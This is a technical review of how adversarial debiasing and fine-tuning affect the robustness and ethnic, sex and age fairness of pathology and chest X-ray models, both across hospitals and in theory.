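Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. The largest change was in Phikon-v2 on images of lymph nodes from five Dutch centres, where the index rose from 0.019 to 0.702. Before fine-tuning, 98% of the neighbours that counted shared an image's centre but not its tissue class. None of the five centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals.

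The improvement is in the representation, however, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a diagnostic tool would perform when moved to another hospital. Ordinary performance also improved for every model, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that Filiot and colleagues had not published a description of their training method as of September 2026, and presents an open alternative called SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses a public set of 91 slides, made by staining thin neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanning each on seven machines. The slides are aligned, so any location on one has a counterpart on all the others.

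In each training step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations from two slides made under different conditions. For every patch on one slide, the encoder has to pick out its counterpart among the 900 on the other. Leaving out some weights, the loss for one patch is

−ln( exp(s₁/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) ),

where s_j is the similarity between the patch and candidate j, candidate 1 is the true counterpart, and τ is a constant of 0.07. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner is no help in finding the right one. The encoder can lower the loss only by representing the tissue in a way that survives the change.

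SPECTRA raised the index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. But average performance also rose on two benchmarks they didn't use for that choice, one for predicting gene activity and one for classifying slides. Calibration got worse for several models.

The method has an advantage over an adversary because its data cover the same 46 types of tissue with every stain and scanner, so neither can serve as a proxy for disease. But it removes only the differences that staining and scanning create, not those that arise because hospitals treat different patients.

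Some evidence also suggests that an adaptor works too late in the network. Filiot and colleagues tested whether H-Optimus-0 could match images of the same tissue from different scanners, using features from each of its layers. After fine-tuning, the model reached a given level of performance about eight layers earlier and also did better at the final layer. They conclude that correcting only the output can reduce the scanner's influence but probably can't remove it. They did not test an adversarial adaptor, so this is only indirect evidence against one.

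Researchers can also use gradient reversal while pretraining the encoder. *AdvDINO* does this for lung cancer images, although it targets the individual slide rather than the hospital. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, fine-tune the encoder using a direct measure of the distance between hospitals' features, which avoids the instability of training two opposing networks. They tested on a hospital that had not supplied the labelled data, with and without access to that hospital's unlabelled images, and report consistent improvements. For pathology, this is closer to the test that Zhang and Luber's study lacks.

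### When the hospital stands in for the disease

An adversary that ignores the diagnosis attacks signs of disease when disease rates differ, as explained earlier. A short calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a model has the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f at hospitals A and B, but the share of patients who are ill, π, differs. The share that the model flags at each hospital is

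πt + (1 − π)f = f + π(t − f).

If the prediction reveals nothing about the hospital, this share must be the same at both, so

(π_A − π_B)(t − f) = 0.

Since the disease rates differ, t must equal f, which means the model flags ill and well patients equally often and is useless. The only other way to hide the hospital is to have different error rates at the two hospitals, which debiasing is supposed to prevent.

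The share of images a model flags can differ greatly between hospitals even when its error rates are the same. In the chest X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at another. A model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 at both hospitals would flag 41% of the first hospital's images and 21% of the second's.

The problem didn't noticeably affect Zhang and Li's model at its training hospitals, where AUROC stayed the same. Either the outcomes were about equally common at all three hospitals, or the adversary was too weak to affect performance much. Zhang and Li don't report the outcome rates, so we can't tell which.

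A conditional adversary, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis, accounts for differences in disease rates between hospitals but not for differences in case mix. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients at a referral hospital have both lungs affected, compared with 30% at a local one. Disease in both lungs then helps the adversary identify the referral hospital, so training pushes the encoder to remove a real sign of severe disease. *ALFA* (2023) similarly argues that hospital-specific features in tissue images can be useful for diagnosis.

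### Which data designs make it worse

The damage an adversary can do depends on how closely the diagnosis and the hospital are linked in the training data. Cramér's V measures this link on a scale from 0 to 1. When two hospitals have the same number of patients and half of all patients are ill, V is the difference between the two hospitals' shares of ill patients. The table assumes 100 patients from each hospital.

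| Cramér's V | Ill patients at A | Ill patients at B | Accuracy of guessing the hospital from the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

At V = 0.9, a perfect diagnosis would reveal the hospital 95% of the time, so an ordinary adversary would penalise it heavily. A conditional adversary would have only five ill patients from B to compare with the 95 from A. At V = 1 it would have no patients to compare, so it would put no pressure on the encoder, and the predictor could reach perfect training accuracy by recognising the hospital. The ordinary adversary would instead push the encoder to discard information about the disease along with information about the hospital. No choice of α can fix either problem, because nothing in such data distinguishes signs of the disease from signs of the hospital.

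Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how the accuracy of pathology models changes as V rises. They used four sets of skin, breast and lung cancer slides, each set drawn from two centres. For each set, they trained classifiers at five levels of V from 0 to 1, using the same number of slides each time, and tested them on slides in which centre and diagnosis were unrelated. Accuracy fell as V rose, substantially for most combinations of model and dataset. CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on text as well as images, lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer sets.

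Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat, a standard batch correction that estimates how far each centre shifts and stretches every feature, and undoes this while trying to preserve biological differences. ComBat lowered balanced accuracy, averaged over the whole range of V, in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14. The average change was a loss of 0.6 percentage points, but single results ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 7.8. Most of the losses on breast cancer types fit the explanation above, since correcting for the centre can also remove information about the diagnosis. They did not test an adversary, which would have had to be trained on the same data.

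Correcting the colours isn't enough either. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports a test on lymph node images in which each tissue class came from only one institution during training. Even after a common form of stain normalisation, several foundation models had AUROCs near zero. A model that relied entirely on the institution would score about 0.5 if institution and class were unrelated in the test images, so a score near zero suggests that the test reversed the link and that the models relied almost entirely on the institution.

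Some widely used data come close to this worst case. In TCGA, each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, as the SPECTRA paper points out. If a classifier is trained to distinguish cancer types and its adversary to predict these codes, V = 1, and the developers may not notice. Zhang and Luber's breast cancer experiment avoids this because both of its diagnoses belong to the same TCGA collection. But they also report a test on two types of lung cancer, which TCGA keeps in separate collections. After adversarial training, accuracy was 22% for the hospital and 93% for the diagnosis. If they again used the site codes, the diagnosis alone would narrow down the hospital, so a representation that predicts the diagnosis this accurately must still contain some information about the hospital, whatever the adversary's score.

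Collecting ill patients at one hospital and healthy controls at another has the same effect. So does taking most of the controls from one hospital's older records. This happened in the COVID-19 hospital experiment, where the pre-pandemic controls all came from Oxford.

### What brain-imaging researchers did about it

Researchers who pool brain scans met this problem before pathology foundation models existed. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained networks for tasks such as estimating a person's age from a scan, while hiding which scanner had produced it. They alternated between training a scanner classifier and adjusting the encoder to lower a "confusion loss",

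−(1/K) Σ ln q_k,

where q_k is the probability that the classifier gives to scanner k, out of K scanners. This loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. Gradient reversal has no such target, and can reward an encoder for making the classifier confidently wrong. With two scanners, that still gives the scanner away, because anyone could swap the two answers.

If one scanner's volunteers are mostly old and another's mostly young, hiding the scanner also hides age. Dinsdale and colleagues therefore tried applying the confusion step only to people in the age range the scanners shared, while still using everyone to learn the main task. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) used a related solution in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* to predict HIV infection from brain scans. To hide age, which was linked to infection in their data, they trained the adversary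 only on people without HIV. The adversary could then learn how age changes a healthy brain without also learning the link between age and infection. Developers could treat the hospital the same way, as long as every hospital supplies some healthy people.

Both solutions depend on overlap between the groups. The matched slides in SPECTRA overlap completely, because every scanner images the same tissue. Hospitals can't treat the same patients, but developers can create overlap by discarding data. For example, if 10% of 1,000 patients are ill at one hospital and 30% of 1,000 at another, keeping all 100 ill patients and only 233 of the well ones at the first hospital brings both rates to 30%. The diagnosis then no longer helps an ordinary adversary identify the hospital, so training doesn't push the model to discard information about it. However, this removes two thirds of the first hospital's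 records and makes the disease three times as common in its training data as it really is there, so the developers would have to recalibrate the model before use. Weighting the patients, as Li and colleagues do, keeps all the records but relies heavily on the few ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rare. If the model will serve only hospitals that supplied training data, it may be simpler to include each patient's hospital as an input.

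## What removing group information costs, in theory and in controlled experiments

Adversarial training that hides a patient's hospital or ethnic group can also remove information about the disease. Part of this loss is mathematically unavoidable, and the rest depends on how developers train and choose their models.

### The lowest error that demographic parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a model has to make errors if it satisfies demographic parity and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. For one group, let π be the share of patients who are ill, m the share who are ill and missed, and a the share who are well and flagged. The error rate is e = m + a, and the share of patients flagged is

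s = π − m + a.

So s differs from π by |a − m|, which is never more than a + m. This means that e ≥ |s − π|. Demographic parity makes s the same in both groups, which gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |s − π₁| + |s − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|.

The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the disease rates. In the COVID-19 data, 4.27% of the Birmingham patients and 12.2% of the Bedfordshire patients were infected. A model that flags the same share of patients in both groups must have error rates that add up to at least 7.9 percentage points, so at least one must be about 4 points or more.

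Some models reach this minimum. Suppose a test can identify every infected patient but has to flag 8% of patients at each hospital group. Among 1,000 patients at Birmingham, it would flag 80, of whom only 43 are infected, giving 37 false alarms. Among 1,000 at Bedfordshire, it would flag 80 of the 122 infected patients and miss the other 42. Demographic parity causes all 79 of these errors.

For a realistic screening test, the bound is too low to matter much. The ethnicity-debiased COVID-19 model wrongly flagged about 30% of uninfected patients at Birmingham and 18% at Bedfordshire, so its two error rates already added up to more than 40 points. The bound also doesn't account for group size. A small group can bear all the added errors while overall accuracy barely changes.

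If the shares flagged differ by g between the two groups, the bound falls to |π₁ − π₂| − g. Zhao and Gordon tested how the errors grow as g shrinks on the Adult census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. Their adversary was trained to predict a person's sex from the last hidden layer.

| Strength of debiasing | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates, added | Gap in share flagged |
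|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising the adversary's strength to 5 closed five sixths of the parity gap and added only 0.020 to the combined error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 and hardly changed the gap. The theoretical minimum error rose by only 0.004 over that range, so nearly all of the extra error came from setting the strength too high.

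### Why equalized odds escapes the bound

A perfect test satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Equalized odds therefore can't force a model to make errors. The algebra agrees. If both groups have the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f, the shares flagged differ by |π₁ − π₂|(t − f). With that gap, the bound becomes

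e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|(1 − t + f),

which is zero for a perfect test.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove a similar result for representations that hide the group only among patients with the same diagnosis. They add that this removes an obstacle to accuracy but does not ensure it, since a model that flags nobody also satisfies equalized odds. They therefore train the predictor to lower the sum of its false negative and false positive rates, (1 − t) + f, instead of its overall error. Under equalized odds, no group's error rate can exceed this sum, because the error rate is π(1 − t) + (1 − π)f, where π is the share of the group with the diagnosis.

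Equalized odds can also hold after some changes that break demographic parity. Suppose a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in each patient who has it. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, but the model flags a larger share of that group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, showed this by training models on data in which both groups had the same outcome rate and testing them on data in which the rates differed. For a model trained to hide the group from everyone's data, the gap in the share flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. For one trained to hide it only among people with the same true label, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03. This matters for diseases such as COVID-19, whose prevalence changes with every wave.

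### Equal error rates conflict with calibration

Suppose a COVID-19 test has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 at both Birmingham and Bedfordshire, so that it satisfies equalized odds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged patient is infected is

- at Birmingham: (0.9 × 0.0427) / (0.9 × 0.0427 + 0.3 × 0.9573) = 0.12
- at Bedfordshire: (0.9 × 0.122) / (0.9 × 0.122 + 0.3 × 0.878) = 0.29

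The same flag means a 12% risk in one place and a 29% risk in the other. The general reason is easier to see in odds, the number of ill patients for each well one:

odds of illness after a flag = (t / f) × odds of illness before it.

Equalized odds gives both groups the same ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate (t/f), which is 3 here. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 3 in each group. Because the groups have different odds before the flag, their odds after it differ in the same proportion. The odds after a flag are equal only if the groups have the same disease rate or the test produces no false positives.

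The same argument applies to a risk score that satisfies equalized odds at every threshold. Each value of the score multiplies the odds by the same amount in both groups, so a score that corresponds to a 20% risk at Bedfordshire corresponds to a 7% risk at Birmingham. Recalibrating the score at each hospital makes its risk estimates accurate, but it then no longer satisfies equalized odds at every threshold. Zhao and Gordon credit two earlier proofs of this conflict, Chouldechova's for yes-or-no decisions and Kleinberg and colleagues' for risk scores.

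Developers can avoid part of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring equal error rates at only one threshold. Parikh and colleagues point out that a calibrated score can still meet this requirement. Training against an adversary that receives the full risk score or the representation is meant to equalize error rates at every threshold, which is more than a hospital with a single decision threshold needs.

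The researchers measured these costs on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They discarded half of one group's positive cases to make the groups' rates differ strongly. Most well-known methods had failed to remove the group information, so for their main results they used fair normalizing flows, which match the groups' distributions directly. The calibration gap in the table compares how far each group's average predicted risk was from its observed rate.

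| Data | What training hides | AUROC | Gap in share flagged | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Nothing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census | Group | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census | Group, among people with the same label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Group | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
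| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Group, among people with the same label | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The census results match the theory closely. Hiding the group altogether severely worsened both accuracy and equalized odds, while hiding it among people with the same label did not. The effects were milder on X-rays, where hiding the patient's sex altogether lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and halved the equalized-odds gap. The results for an enlarged heart were nearly the same. Hiding the group altogether widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the seven tasks and narrowed it in the other three.

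The X-ray results were probably milder in part because the removal was incomplete. A probe could still predict the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains the gains in earlier studies. But calibration on the X-rays got worse in both cases, as the theory predicts.

### Can removal help if the test patients resemble the training patients?

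Zhao and Gordon's bound covers only differences in disease rates between groups. Jones and colleagues make a broader claim that also covers groups whose disease looks different or whose doctors label it differently. They argue that if the training and test data come from the same distribution, removing group information can't be both effective and harmless. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that standard training would have kept, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the input that helps predict the label.

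As before, D stands for the features that the disease causes, G for those that come from belonging to a group, and Y for the label. A dataset is unbiased if G adds nothing to the prediction once the model has D. The argument has four steps:

1. A representation that reveals nothing about the group can depend only on D, because G reveals the group.
2. Standard training uses exactly those features that help to predict the label. It therefore ignores G if the training data are unbiased and uses G if they are biased.
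3. Removal can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.
4. Removal can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased, since otherwise the model loses something useful when it loses G.

Data from a single distribution can't be both biased and unbiased, so removal can't be both effective and harmless. The fourth step follows from a standard identity,

I(Y; D, G) = I(Y; D) + I(Y; G | D),

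where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A representation that depends only on D can contain at most the first term. It loses nothing only if the second term is zero, which is the definition of an unbiased dataset.

#### Where the argument could fail

The second step assumes unlimited data and successful training. A network trained on few patients may learn group features that don't help its predictions, and an adversary might improve accuracy by preventing this. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets, but it could matter for clinical records. The COVID-19 ethnicity model's training data included only 25 infected Black patients.

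The first step is too strong, as an example with pulse oximeters shows. Suppose an oximeter reads one point too high for patients with dark skin, and another input reveals skin tone. A network can use that input to subtract one point from these patients' readings. If true oxygen levels are distributed alike in both groups, the corrected reading contains no information about skin tone, even though the network needed skin tone to calculate it. The corrected reading is also as useful for predicting the disease as the raw reading and skin tone together. If standard training had left skin tone readable in the representation, an adversary could remove it without making predictions less accurate, even when the test patients are exactly like the training patients.

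The conclusion is safer when recorded disease rates differ between groups and the input identifies the group. If the rates are 4% and 12%, for example, predictions that use all the available information will average 4% in one group and 12% in the other. Those predictions reveal something about the group, so hiding the group must lose information. Jones and colleagues' result is therefore convincing for differences in prevalence and for differences in labelling that change the recorded rates, but it doesn't hold for every difference in how the disease looks.

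### Experiments with deliberately added bias

Jones and colleagues also tested removal on medical images, using two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retina photographs. Some datasets record more than one protected attribute, such as age, sex and race, so there were eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. The task was always to tell images with any disease from images without one.

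The researchers treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each. In every version they altered half of the ill patients in one group, such as women or non-White patients, and left the other group alone:

- To change presentation, they made these patients' images less sharp.
- To change prevalence, they deleted these patients from the dataset.
- To change annotation, they relabelled these patients as healthy.

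They trained three kinds of model: a standard one, one with an adversary, and one with adversaries that compare only patients with the same diagnosis. They trained each kind on four versions of the data for each of eleven pairs, using five random starts each time, for a total of 660 training runs.

When both the training and test data were unaltered, the adversary never clearly improved accuracy in either group, and it reduced accuracy in some datasets. This agrees with the theory, as does *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of ten medical imaging datasets in which three adversarial methods did not beat standard training by a statistically significant margin.

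Other tests used biased training data and unaltered test data, where the theory allows for a benefit. The adversary helped the disadvantaged group when that group's training images were blurred and the two groups were easy to tell apart. It gave little benefit when the researchers had instead deleted or relabelled patients. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the adversary substantially reduced accuracy in both, whatever the kind of bias. Adversaries that took the diagnosis into account showed the same pattern.

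The researchers suggest that the harm depends on how clearly an image reveals the group. If it reveals the group only faintly, the features that do so may be closely mixed with signs of the disease, so an adversary can't remove them without damaging those signs too. If the group is obvious, the network can drop the features that reveal it and keep the rest.

Dataset size could also explain some of this pattern. The retina dataset, in which sex was hard to recognise, has only 420 images, while the two chest X-ray datasets, in which race was easy to recognise, have more than 200,000 each. Jones and colleagues used the same training settings for all the datasets, and chose the strength of the adversarial training so that the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group. A strength that works on 200,000 X-rays may be too much for 420 photographs. A fairer test would shrink the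 X-ray datasets to the size of the small ones and tune the strength separately for each dataset.

The added biases are also simpler than real ones. For example, a hospital that refers patients late changes more than the sharpness of their scans. But Jones and colleagues admit that real data rarely allow such a controlled test, because developers who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead.

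### Levelling down

A fairness gap can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. The invented screening test described earlier detected 90 of 100 ill patients in group A and 30 of 40 in group B. Its developers could close the gap by detecting six more patients in B, or by missing 15 more in A, which would help nobody. Philosophers call the second change levelling down.

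Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why common methods tend to produce levelling down. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness condition. They lose the least accuracy by changing decisions about patients close to the threshold, since the model is least certain about them. Flagging slightly more of these patients in group B and slightly fewer in group A reduces accuracy only a little. Raising B all the way to A's level would reduce it more, because the model would have to flag patients in B whose predicted risk is much lower.

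The result can be worse in image recognition, where fairness methods can lower accuracy for both groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods, including an adversarial one, on CelebA, a large collection of face photographs. The networks predicted 13 features, and the protected attribute was whether the person was male. Every existing method in the comparison lowered accuracy even in the group that already had the lower accuracy. All but one of the methods tested also lowered the true positive rate. The usual fairness measures still improved, because the better-off group lost more.

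Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to networks that can memorise their training data. A network that classifies every training image correctly satisfies equalized odds on those images, so an adversary that reads its predictions on them has nothing left to correct. The gap on new images then comes almost entirely from differences in how well the network generalises to each group. A method can still shrink that gap by making the network worse in general, because a network that guesses at random also satisfies equalized odds.

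Their own solution was to generate extra training images. In one test with 10,000 real images, this raised accuracy in the worse-off group from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The change was small, but it shows that a group can gain accuracy while the fairness measure gets worse. In their main comparison, the generated images also lowered true positive rates, which would be a disadvantage in a screening test.

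Results from face photographs may not carry over to medical scans, and a model that uses noisy blood tests is less likely to fit its training data perfectly. But levelling down also occurs with patient data. As described earlier, Pfohl and colleagues found that a direct penalty for violating equalized odds usually reduced accuracy in every group of patients. The COVID-19 studies mainly report how much error rates vary across ethnic groups, so readers can't tell whether any group gained. That would require each group's true and false positive rates before and after debiasing.

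#### Is levelling down ever justified?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that making a model perform worse for one group to match another is rarely justified. In cancer screening, lowering the detection rate for White patients leaves more of them untreated and doesn't help any Black patient. They also argue that this approach can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and that it draws attention away from harder solutions such as better data and better access to care. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as a true positive rate of at least 0.85, instead of requiring the rates to match.

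Zong and colleagues distinguish allocating scarce resources from diagnosis. When patients compete for limited intensive-care beds, one group's gain is another's loss, so equality between groups matters in itself. For diagnosis, they prefer the model that does best for its worst-off group, because one patient's correct result takes nothing from anyone else. Most of the models discussed here are for diagnosis or screening, where this second standard fits better. A fairness gap is still a useful sign that one group gets worse results, but closing it shouldn't be the only goal.

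### Should a model be free of group information?

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue for several reasons that a model is not unfair merely because it contains information about a patient's race. Some researchers treat any such information as a danger because networks can recognise race from an X-ray.

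If a disease is more common in one group than in another, an accurate prediction of it is already evidence of the patient's group. The evidence grows when a model predicts many diseases, because small differences in rates between the groups add up. In a simulation, Petersen and colleagues showed that the true diagnoses alone, without any image, identify the group more accurately as the number of diseases rises.

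Removing group information can also make a model worse when patients with the same diagnosis differ between groups. For example, dense breast tissue can obscure an image, so if one group has more of it, a good model should be less certain about that group's images. An adversary that compares patients with the same diagnosis would penalise this lower certainty because it reveals the group. The model might then have to express more confidence than the images justify.

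Hiding the group can also require the model to treat patients differently by group. In the oximeter example, the network hides skin tone by correcting the readings of dark-skinned patients only, which is medically right. But if ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the network can make the groups look alike only by giving a mild case in one group the same representation as a severe case in the other. Two patients with equally severe disease would then get different predicted risks because of their group.

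Petersen and colleagues see possible benefits in letting a model encode a patient's group. Forms record a few fixed categories, but a network can learn a gradual scale of the physical features that matter for a disease. This might serve patients of mixed ancestry better than a correction based on a recorded label. The researchers call this picture idealised, and whether a given network learns such a scale needs to be tested.

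The opposing concern is that a model may use the group as a shortcut, which could lead it to repeat past discrimination or fail where the link between group and disease is different. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, tested a chest X-ray model that had learned from images and radiologists' reports. It missed disease more unequally across groups than three radiologists did. A linear probe on the model recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while the radiologists identified race little better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model's encoding of race could explain the unequal missed diagnoses, but they show only that the two occur together.

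Other evidence on chest X-rays, however, suggests that models learn little or nothing about race from being trained to detect a single disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which such models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs.

There is also a policy argument for removal. Were (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, notes that a growing number of recommendations call for taking race out of certain health models because race and its proxies have harmed large groups of patients. The kidney formula that multiplied results for Black patients is one example of how race has been used. But Were also writes that including race appropriately can reveal differences in outcomes that would otherwise be missed.

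The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither defends shortcuts. Petersen and colleagues accept that mildly discouraging a model from encoding the group too strongly may help, and that removing group information can be useful when a new hospital supplies scans without diagnoses. Parikh and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote the earlier paper, replace it with new experiments and go further. In every dataset, standard training encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required. Hiding the group among people with the same label lowered AUROC by no more than 0.03 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap in six of the seven tasks. They conclude that developers should reduce the encoding to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate and fair, and see no reason to prefer hiding the group altogether.

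Whether developers should remove a feature depends on whether its link to the disease will hold where they plan to use the model. An adversary can't account for this because it is trained only to detect which features reveal the group. It penalises a medically useful neutrophil count in the same way as a metal marker on an X-ray. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) erases demographic information from trained models that read retina photographs, then uses age-matched patients to try to determine whether the resulting loss of accuracy reflects a shortcut or biology that age and disease share. Developers could run a similar check before training an adversary, to learn how much of what they plan to remove is medically useful.

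## Whether ethnic fairness in medical imaging survives a change of hospital

If the proof by Jones and colleagues is right, removing group information can help only when a model's new patients differ from those it was trained on, so adversarial debiasing has its best chance of helping at a new hospital. Yet the ethnicity-debiased COVID-19 model's detection rates became more equal at the hospitals that supplied its training data and hardly changed elsewhere. The largest test on medical images is the 2024 chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the COVID-19 model.

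### How the chest X-ray study worked

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other datasets. Each model predicted either fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or "No Finding", which means the patient looks healthy. The team trained one model for every combination of these four predictions, four protected attributes (race, sex, age, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random starts.

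Two of the six methods, DANN and its conditional version CDANN, use an adversary that takes the model's representation as input. The other four are standard training, a method that samples small groups more often (ReSample), one that concentrates on the group with the highest loss (GroupDRO), and one that averages the model's weights over the course of training.

| Dataset | Place | Images | Labelled "No Finding" | From Black patients |
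|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 15.6% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | not recorded |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | not recorded | not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | not recorded |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | not recorded |

Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so the study can't show whether fairness between ethnic groups survives a move to Spain or Vietnam. All its external results on race come from one move between two American hospitals.

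The researchers compared Black patients with White patients, women with men, people aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100, and Black women with White men. The gap was the difference between the two groups in how often the model missed illness, which for "No Finding" is the false positive rate. They set the decision threshold to maximise the F1 score, apparently separately for each dataset. A new hospital would need some labelled scans of its own to do the same, and it might see different gaps if it kept the Boston threshold.

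They also measured how strongly each model encoded the patient's group, using the linear probe described earlier.

### Results at the home hospital

Models that encoded race more strongly also had larger racial gaps. For effusion, the correlation between the two was 0.71, so differences in encoding could account statistically for about half of the variation in the gap. The corresponding correlations were 0.59 for sex when predicting pneumothorax and 0.82 for age when predicting "No Finding". These figures don't prove that encoding causes the gaps, because a training method can reduce both for separate reasons.

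Differences in disease prevalence explain only some of the gaps. When Yang and colleagues balanced the test images by age, race and disease, the racial gap for "No Finding" shrank, but significant gaps remained for other combinations.

Debiasing worked well in Boston. With standard training, the false negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. DANN closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC, and so did GroupDRO, which has no adversary. DANN and CDANN gave similar results in models trained to recognise 14 findings at once.

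Models with smaller fairness gaps did worse on other measures. For "No Finding", they had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.64 for race and −0.85 for age. Theory predicts this conflict between equal error rates and calibration. The fairer models also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a measure of how well a model finds true cases without including false ones.

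### Results at new hospitals

Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too. Yang and colleagues tested whether the same was true of fairness by comparing each model's gap in Boston with its gap in the external data, for all 16 combinations of prediction and attribute. The correlation was at least 0.5 in eight combinations, positive but weaker in three, and negative in five.

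The correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and at Stanford was highest for effusion and age, at 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones at Stanford. Among models that detected an enlarged heart, those that best balanced accuracy and racial fairness in Boston often did not do so at Stanford.

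For sex and age, this comparison pooled all five external datasets, which can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist at any one hospital. The NIH data, for example, contain about 30 times as many images from people aged 18 to 40 as from people over 80. If a model missed disease more often at the NIH than elsewhere, its pooled miss rate would be higher for the younger group, even if it missed disease equally often in both age groups within each hospital. The results for race avoid this problem because they come only from Stanford.

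The researchers then looked at each external dataset separately, which gave 42 settings, each a combination of dataset, prediction and attribute. They considered only models whose AUROC in Boston was close to that of the best standard model. In each setting, they compared a chosen model with an "oracle", the model that turned out to have the smallest gap at the new hospital. The chosen model's excess gap is its gap minus the oracle's.

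Two results favoured removing group information. When Yang and colleagues took the model from each training method that was fairest in Boston, DANN's had the smallest average excess gap. When they chose among the models from all the methods, picking the one that encoded the patient's group least gave a smaller average excess gap than picking the one that was fairest in Boston.

Only eight of the 42 settings involve race, alone in four and combined with sex in the other four. The published averages cover all 42, so the advantage could come entirely from the age and sex settings.

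### Why encoding can be a better guide than fairness at home

A debiasing method does best on average, yet fairness at the training hospital is an unreliable guide to fairness at a new one. These results are compatible because a method can have the smallest average excess gap over 42 settings and still do badly in several of them.

A model can also be fair at the hospital where it was trained for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose poor images there cause a model to miss disease 6 percentage points more often in group B than in group A. A model that recognises group B could raise those patients' risk scores and cut the gap to 1 point, while a model that can't recognise the group would keep the full gap.

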